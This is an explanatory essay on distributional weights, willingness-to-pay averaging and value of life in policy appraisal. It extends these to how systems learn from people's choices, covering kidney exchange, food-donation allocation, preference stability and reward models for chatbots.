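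Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a study for the UK transport department, points out that weighted benefits are no longer amounts of money. An analyst can use them to rank projects, but can't simply compare them with an unweighted cost, because the result depends on which income is the reference. Suppose a footpath would cost £150 and be worth £100 to Sue. With the median as the reference, her weighted benefit is £246 and the path passes. But the median is only a convenient choice, and if the analyst used Sue's income instead, her weight would be 1 and the path would fail. Weighting the cost as well solves the problem, though the analyst then has to know who pays. If David pays the £150, the weighted benefit is four times the weighted cost whichever income is the reference.

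### Efficiency and the final beneficiaries

Weights can favour a project with smaller monetary benefits. Batley quotes an example by the American legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein, in which an agency has $10 million for a flood barrier. The agency could save 50 houses worth $210,000 each in a community where households earn $150,000, or 100 houses worth $90,000 each in one where they earn $50,000. The unweighted benefits are $10.5 million and $9 million, so the richer community gets the barrier. If ε is 1, a dollar in the richer community counts a third as much as a dollar in the poorer one. The benefits are then $3.5 million and $9 million, so the poorer community gets the barrier.

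*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* argues that applying weights to property losses could create substantial inefficiencies. In the flood example, the agency could protect the richer community and tax its residents $9 million to compensate the poorer one. The richer residents would still be $1.5 million better off than with no barrier. That is a good argument if the government actually collects the tax and pays the compensation, but otherwise the poorer families lose their homes. Taxes also create inefficiency, because they discourage some people from working.

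The more practical difficulty is finding out who benefits in the end. A faster bus service to a poor district saves its tenants time, but landlords may then raise the rent. Suppose the tenants have Sue's income and gain £1 million, which has a weighted value of £2.46 million. If landlords with David's income take half of this gain through higher rents, the weighted value falls to £1.43 million. Batley and colleagues at Leeds looked for evidence on how much of a transport benefit passes to landlords, employers and customers, but found nothing precise enough to put into a formula. Few British transport models even divide travellers by income. Unweighted analysis avoids these problems only by assuming that a pound is worth the same to everyone.

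### Official rules in Britain and the United States

The UK government gives its officials the formula above, with ε set at 1.3 and incomes adjusted for household size. Officials don't have to apply it to every project, but they should estimate how a project affects each group's welfare when redistribution is an aim or the effects on different groups are very large. If they use weights, they must also show the unweighted result, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. For the lorries, a minister would see a gain of £300 beside a loss of £84. Batley reports that governments around the world rarely use such weights, and never for transport.

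In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its rules for analysing regulations, and allowed agencies to use a formula of the same kind with ε at 1.4. With that value, a dollar for a household on half the median income counted about seven times as much as a dollar for one on twice the median. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and to other final rules only from January 2025. The new administration withdrew the revision in February 2025. Under the restored 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, without weighting the total.

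Specialists had disagreed about the revision before the change of government. The economist Kenkel told the office that its draft no longer described standard cost-benefit analysis, which measures efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) examines the comments of the nine experts the government had asked to review the draft, and concludes that most of them thought its changes on distribution were ill-advised. These are reasons to keep considering an unweighted total, but that total isn't neutral either, since using it means choosing ε = 0.

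### One value for every life

When valuing safety, governments usually avoid the problem by using the same value for every death prevented. Suppose Sue would pay £10 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and David would pay £40. Their answers imply values of £1 million and £4 million per death prevented. The UK government instead uses an average from a representative sample, which for these two would be £2.5 million. Preventing a death in Sue's street then counts as much as preventing one in David's. David still has more influence on the average, because his £40 is four-fifths of the £50 total.

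A common value helps Sue when other people pay for her safety, but it can hurt her when she has to pay for it herself. Suppose a law requires every car to have a £20 device that cuts the driver's risk by 1 in 100,000. At the common value, the benefit is £25 per driver, so the law passes, and Sue has to spend £20 on something worth £10 to her. If taxpayers funded the device, she would probably be glad to have it.

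An analyst also shouldn't add distributional weights to a common value, because averaging has already removed the effect of income on the value of each death prevented. With ε at 1.3, the weights would make preventing a death among people with Sue's income count six times as much as preventing one among people with David's. Weighting people's own values makes lives count equally only if WTP for safety rises with income at exactly the rate the weights fall. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* argues that it doesn't, and that weights would therefore lead to unequal protection.

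Health services leave money out of the comparison between patients and count every QALY equally, apart from adjustments such as NICE's extra weight for severe illness. Income has no direct effect on the underlying survey either, because Sue and David both answer on the same scale from death to full health. Using the same scale assumes that the difference between death and full health matters equally to both of them, which nobody can check.

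Counting every QALY equally can make saving one person's life count for less than saving another's. Suppose an emergency treatment costs £900,000 and gives a patient 40 more years. If she lives them at a utility of 0.9, she gains 36 QALYs at £25,000 each. If she has a lasting disability and lives them at 0.6, she gains 24 QALYs at £37,500 each, which is above NICE's usual limit. The value of preventing a road death is the same whether or not the person is disabled, and the same for a pensioner as for a child. Officials who say they treat everyone equally therefore have to say whether they give equal weight to pounds, lives or years of healthy life.

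### Mean or median

Analysts also have to choose between the mean and the median. The mean multiplied by the number of people gives the total they would pay, which the compensation test requires. Half the population would pay at least the median, so it predicts the result of a vote on a project that charges everyone equally.

If five households would pay £0, £10, £10, £20 and £460 for a new footbridge, the mean is £100 and the median is £10. At a cost of £50 per household, the bridge is worth building judged by the mean, because the total benefit is £500 and the total cost is £250. But a £50 tax to fund it would lose a vote by four to one. Using the mean assumes that the fifth household's large gain can make up for the others' losses and that a pound is worth the same to all five, while using the median ignores how strongly people feel. If someone in the fifth household uses a wheelchair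 and has no other way to reach the shops, the median gives the worse answer.

Another weakness of the median is that the values of separate projects may not add up to the value of the projects together. Suppose five residents would each pay £100 for a bridge near their own home and nothing for the other four bridges. The median value of each bridge is zero, so a council that relies on medians builds none of them. Yet the median value of all five together is £100, because every resident would pay that much for the set. The residents' preferences are coherent, and the contradiction comes from how the council combined them. Means would add up correctly, at £20 for each bridge and £100 for all five.

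But a few very large answers can determine a mean. If 995 people in a survey offer £10 for a cleaner river and five offer £10,000, the mean is about £60. In a city of 100,000 households, the estimated benefit is £6 million with those five people and £1 million without them, so whether a £3 million scheme is worth its cost depends on 0.5% of the sample. Some of the five may be rich and devoted to the river, while others may have added a zero by mistake or wanted to make a point. The bird survey had a milder version of this problem, with means more than three times the medians. Alaska's economists calculated their total for the *Exxon Valdez* spill from the median, so it did not estimate everything Americans would have paid.

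Choice experiments can produce extreme values even when nobody names one, because WTP is the weight on the good, *a*, divided by the weight on cost, *b*. Suppose *a* is 20 for everyone, while *b* is spread evenly between almost nothing and 2. The median WTP is about £20. The mean depends on the people who hardly care about cost:

| Lowest value of *b* | Median WTP | Mean WTP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £20 | £53 |
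| 0.0001 | £20 | £99 |
| 0 | £20 | Infinite |

Hess notes that several common statistical assumptions about *b* have this effect. Survey answers rarely show whether a respondent's weight on cost is 0.01 or 0.0001, because people with either weight accept nearly every price in the survey. The analyst's assumption about these respondents' weights can therefore determine the mean.

For a taxpayer-funded project, a planner should normally start from the mean, since the median can hide large losses to a minority. The planner should also publish the median and show how the mean changes without the highest 1% of answers. If leaving out those answers would change the decision, the survey alone isn't enough to decide, and someone needs to find out whether those respondents meant what they said.

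### Correcting before or after averaging

If the analyst also corrects people's answers, the result depends on whether the correction comes before or after averaging. Suppose two people answer a standard gamble with 0.90 and 0.50. The formula based on prospect theory, with the standard parameters, turns these into utilities of 0.65 and 0.29, whose average is 0.47. Averaging the answers first gives 0.70, which the formula turns into 0.42.

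The difference could affect a patient's treatment. A complete cure priced at £19,500 a year would cost nearly £37,000 per QALY if the utility of the illness is 0.47, and about £33,600 if it is 0.42. NICE's usual limit of £35,000 lies between the two.

The order matters because the correction curve rises steeply near the top of the scale, so the high answer keeps more of its value when the analyst corrects it separately. Elsewhere the curve is closer to a straight line, so for answers of 0.10 and 0.50, both orders give about 0.19.

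With the correction for loss aversion in money values, the effect is reversed. Suppose every household near the wood would pay £100 to keep it, but half would accept £100 to lose it and the other half would want £556. Averaging first gives £100 and £328, and the square root of their product is £181, as before. Correcting each household first gives £100 for one half and £236 for the other, with an average of £168. For 10,000 households, the loss is £1.81 million if the analyst averages first and £1.68 million if the analyst corrects first. A road worth £1.75 million to drivers would pass only if the analyst corrected first.

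Correcting the answers before averaging them accounts for differences between individuals, because each person's own answer goes through the formula, whereas averaging first applies the formula to 0.70, an answer nobody gave. But correcting first only partly accounts for those differences if the analyst uses the same loss aversion and probability weighting for everyone.

Random error is a reason to average people's answers before correcting them. Suppose two people would both answer 0.70 if there were no error, but one says 0.90 and the other 0.50. Their true corrected utility is 0.42, but correcting each answer separately and then averaging gives 0.47, because the correction curve turns random error into bias. Asking everyone the same question twice can show whether the gap between them is error or a real difference, which a single answer from each person can't. The analyst should then average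 each person's answers to reduce the error, correct that average, and only then average across people.

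## What follows for automated systems that learn from people's choices?

Some computer systems turn people's choices into decisions more directly than a planner who averages survey answers and can look at the result before acting on it. Their designers ask people to choose between pairs of options, fit a formula to the choices, and let a program apply the formula to cases the respondents never saw. Researchers have tried this for allocating kidneys and donated food, and chatbot developers do it on a much larger scale. The designers still have to get usable values from inconsistent answers, even though they don't ask what anyone would pay.

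### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, so that Ann's husband gives a kidney to Bob and Bob's sister gives one to Ann. Exchanges in several countries use algorithms to find the swaps that allow the most transplants. If several sets of swaps tie, the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

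Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break the ties. They first asked 100 people online which patient features a policy should consider and which it should ignore. The most popular features to consider were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health, though age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission.

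To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score, *p*. The probability that a respondent chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81%, of respondents would choose the first. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is worth more than four times as much as saving the second. If an exchange maximized the total score, it would save one patient of the first kind rather than four of the second, whose scores total only 0.944. Nobody in the survey had compared one patient with four, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants.

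In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of pairs. The new one matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference. Unlike a road appraisal, the system can therefore work with a correct ranking even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. The researchers called it a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights for real patients.

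### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's answers separate until the last step. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

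The researchers built 23 models to represent donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and time since the last donation, and a program estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. After comparing the two, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and five preferred their own rules.

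For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are ten recipients, a model's first choice gets nine points, its second eight, and its last none. The recipient with the most points comes top. Participants thought that some groups should have more say than others, so the staff's models together get 46% of the votes, recipients' 24%, volunteers' 19% and donors' 11%. A member of staff still makes the final choice from a list of 12.

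The system would have shared the food from 1,760 past donations more evenly than the staff did. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, would have fallen from 68 to 42. The median journey would also have fallen, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. However, the records can't show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the new journeys.

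People sometimes expressed different priorities when they compared pairs than when they wrote rules. One member of staff emphasised travel time when she compared pairs, because they reminded her of her daily work, but emphasised poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the model learned from her comparisons. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers in a test and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case choices. Lee and colleagues let both of them choose which model would vote for them, so no analyst had to decide whether the rules or the comparisons showed their true preferences.

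*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the same voting method could help govern AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. The researchers did not test this, because they assembled and ran the systems centrally.

### The same patient on another day

Both projects learned from answers that could have been different on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

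The 52 people analysed in the larger study picked their usual patient at least 99% of the time in easy cases, but only 86–88% of the time in the three controversial cases. Only five people never changed an answer to any repeated case. Someone who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time if asked twice. People change their choices between lotteries at a similar rate.

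People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. In one of the controversial cases, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. This makes it harder to train a program, because close cases reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. If one patient is better in every respect, choosing her doesn't show whether five more years of life matter more than two more years of waiting.

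The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, the average agreement was:

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions | 73.4% |
| An imaginary person who never changes her rule | 88.6% |

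People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, partly because the comparison understates the difference. Someone who always followed the same rule would still appear to disagree with herself 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the rule exactly. The models used to compare different people should contain less of this error, because they were based on all of each person's sessions.

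In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Programs trained on each person's choices made more mistakes about people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied. For one type of program, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those who were stable in both respects.

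Some participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. A designer should ignore this change if they were tired but follow it if they had worked out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone couldn't show which had happened. Interviews can reveal more. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when interviewers asked for their reasons. Another approach is to model the steps each person takes to reach a decision. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports high accuracy for such models on the earlier kidney data, but a model can predict someone's choices without showing which of them she would stand by.

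### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by asking people to pick the better of two responses to the same request. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

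The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model again, written with utilities. If *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are the utilities of two responses, the probability that someone picks *a* is

*P*(*a* over *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) ÷ [e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)]

This is the kidney formula with *p* = e^*u*. Only the difference between the utilities matters. If they are equal, people pick each response half the time. If they differ by 1, people pick the better one 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2.2, 90% of the time.

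The model assumes that people contradict themselves only at random. Suppose 70% of answers favour a short response over a detailed one, 70% favour the detailed one over a funny one, and 70% favour the funny one over the short one. Each result implies a difference in utility of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. The first two results together put the short response 1.7 above the funny one, but the third puts it 0.85 below. No set of utilities can match all three results, so the best fit gives the three responses the same utility and predicts that people will choose each response in a pair half the time.

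The effects of wording can disappear in the same way. Suppose 70% of people would leave a response about a medicine unchanged, whether or not it already includes a warning. If developers ask half of them about adding the warning and half about removing it, the pooled answers favour the warning 50% of the time, and the model treats people as indifferent. If developers ask only about removing it, the same people appear to prefer the warning, by 0.85 on a log-odds scale. Developers can't tell from the second set of answers alone that the result depends on the question.

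Careless answers bias the estimates here, as they do in yes-or-no surveys, by making preferences look weaker than they are. If 90% of people prefer one response but half the answers are random, only 70% of answers will favor it, and the estimated difference in utility will fall from 2.2 to 0.85.

### Pooling people who differ

Most reward models combine comparisons from many people without accounting for who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as a person's income, mood or flawed reasoning. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that people pick a response over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every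 pair of responses is equally likely to come up.

They give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from poorer ones. To put invented numbers on it, suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains

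(0.2 × 20) − (0.8 × 1) = 3.2

Yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. The choices show how many people prefer each response, but not how much it matters to each of them. The footbridge decision had the same problem, because the vote gave no extra weight to the one household that would have gained a great deal.

A Borda count can also depend on which other options people see. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If A and B are the only options, A wins by 60% to 40%. When C is included, A beats each rival 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and wins. Adding C changed the result even though everyone ranks C below B. A developer could therefore change which response a chatbot learns to give by adding other responses to the comparisons,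 much as a council department could change a programme's value by splitting it up.

People can take advantage of this by lying. If the 60% who prefer A claim to rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose answers train a chatbot can have a similar incentive to lie.

Their remedy is to estimate a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that people disagree or that the data mix different goals. They tested this on comparisons in which some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without being given information about which criterion each person had used. Marking down responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to "jailbreaks", requests designed to get round a chatbot's safety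 training.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people can be when developers train a chatbot on comparisons. Distortion is the highest average utility the chatbot could have given its users, divided by the average utility it gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 4 means that users could end up with a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

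No method can guarantee a distortion lower than about *β* ÷ 2 when *β* is large, where *β* measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. One method achieves this by finding a mix of responses that would win at least half its comparisons against any other mix. RLHF does worse. If developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. If they don't draw the pairs for comparison independently, it may be unbounded. These are worst cases, so a typical chatbot may do much better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups, which matter because a good average can hide large losses to a minority.

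### Separating values from faults in reasoning

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't separate what a person values from how she turns her values into choices, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. A designer who hopes to remove people's mistakes by learning both would therefore need information beyond their behaviour.

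Suppose a woman with back pain refuses a treatment that has a 90% chance of curing her and a 10% chance of killing her. She may reason perfectly and not mind the pain very much. She may hate the pain but exaggerate the risk. She may even want to die but reason so badly that she always picks the option that serves her wishes worst. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits her refusal, and a similar one would fit any other choice she made, so observing more choices can't rule it out.

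Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, doesn't help a system infer what people want from what they choose. One very simple theory is that whatever people do is exactly what they want. This theory fits all behaviour, so a system that adopted it would never treat a choice as a mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reached a similar conclusion about Allais's gambles, where two choices conflict under expected utility theory but the theory doesn't determine which one is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the woman has definite values, which an observer might identify with the right assumptions about how she reasons. Infante and colleagues, however, doubt that she has a complete set of values. If they are right, the values an observer seems to find come partly from the assumption used to make her answers consistent.

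Neither argument rules out learning from people. We can safely assume, for example, that patients don't usually try to make themselves worse off. Asking the woman for her reasons would also help, but only if we assume that her answer reflects her values better than her choice does. Designers can't avoid such assumptions, so they should state them. Sugden asks the same of a planner who chooses a theory of behaviour, a standard of consistency and a rule for getting from one to the other.

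### Language models in place of respondents

Surveys are expensive, so a council or hospital might instead ask a language model how the public would answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), by John Dickerson and colleagues, compared several models with people. The models often weighted patients' features differently than people did, and they rarely expressed indecision. Further training on people's answers improved the match, but the models still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. The wording of the question affected both the models and the people.

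Indecision matters when choices are almost evenly split, as in one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, where people chose one patient 52.9% of the time. A simulated respondent who always chose that patient would agree with the majority but make the split look like a firm preference. A hospital that relied on the simulation wouldn't know that tossing a coin might reflect public opinion better.

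Keswani and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-2, on half of all their participants' answers and used it to predict the rest. It made more mistakes than programs trained on each person separately. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do, but it suggests that a system trained on a whole population can be a poor substitute for its individual members.

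Both tests were about kidneys, so they don't show whether a language model can reproduce what people would pay for a cleaner river. Even a perfect imitation would not solve the planner's problem, because if real households would pay £100 to keep the wood and demand £328 to accept its loss, accurate simulated households would give the same two answers.

### Designing the questions

Boerstler and colleagues advise repeating difficult questions on different days for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also proposes repeating questions, to separate deeply held views from passing ones. Keswani and colleagues want systems to learn from people's reasons as well as their choices.

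Research on valuation surveys suggests further precautions, though these are inferences that none of the kidney, food or chatbot studies tested. One is to word the question in different ways, as well as asking it on different days. In the American lottery surveys, the amounts people would pay and the amounts they would accept were both fairly stable over six months, yet almost unrelated to each other. Repeating only one of those questions would have made the answers look reliable without showing that the other question produced a largely unrelated set. Designers of a kidney system could ask some people which patient should receive the kidney and ask others which patient should keep waiting.

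If a question's wording changes the result, the system could keep the range of results, as Bernheim and Rangel do for a person whose choices conflict. If 70% of people favour Ann over Bob under one wording and 60% do under the other, the system can rank Ann first. If only 40% favour her under the second wording, it could treat the two as tied and leave the choice to a committee or a lottery. This would work well in a kidney exchange, where the scores only break ties, but a chatbot has to respond, so its developers would need a default.

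Designers should also publish their rule for handling inconsistent answers before they see whom it favours. Suppose people give priority to patients with children in the first session and to those who have waited longest in the last. Using only the latest answers would help those who have waited longest, while averaging all the sessions might help patients with children. Designers also have to say whether they correct each person's answers before pooling them or correct the pooled result, since the order can change the decision.
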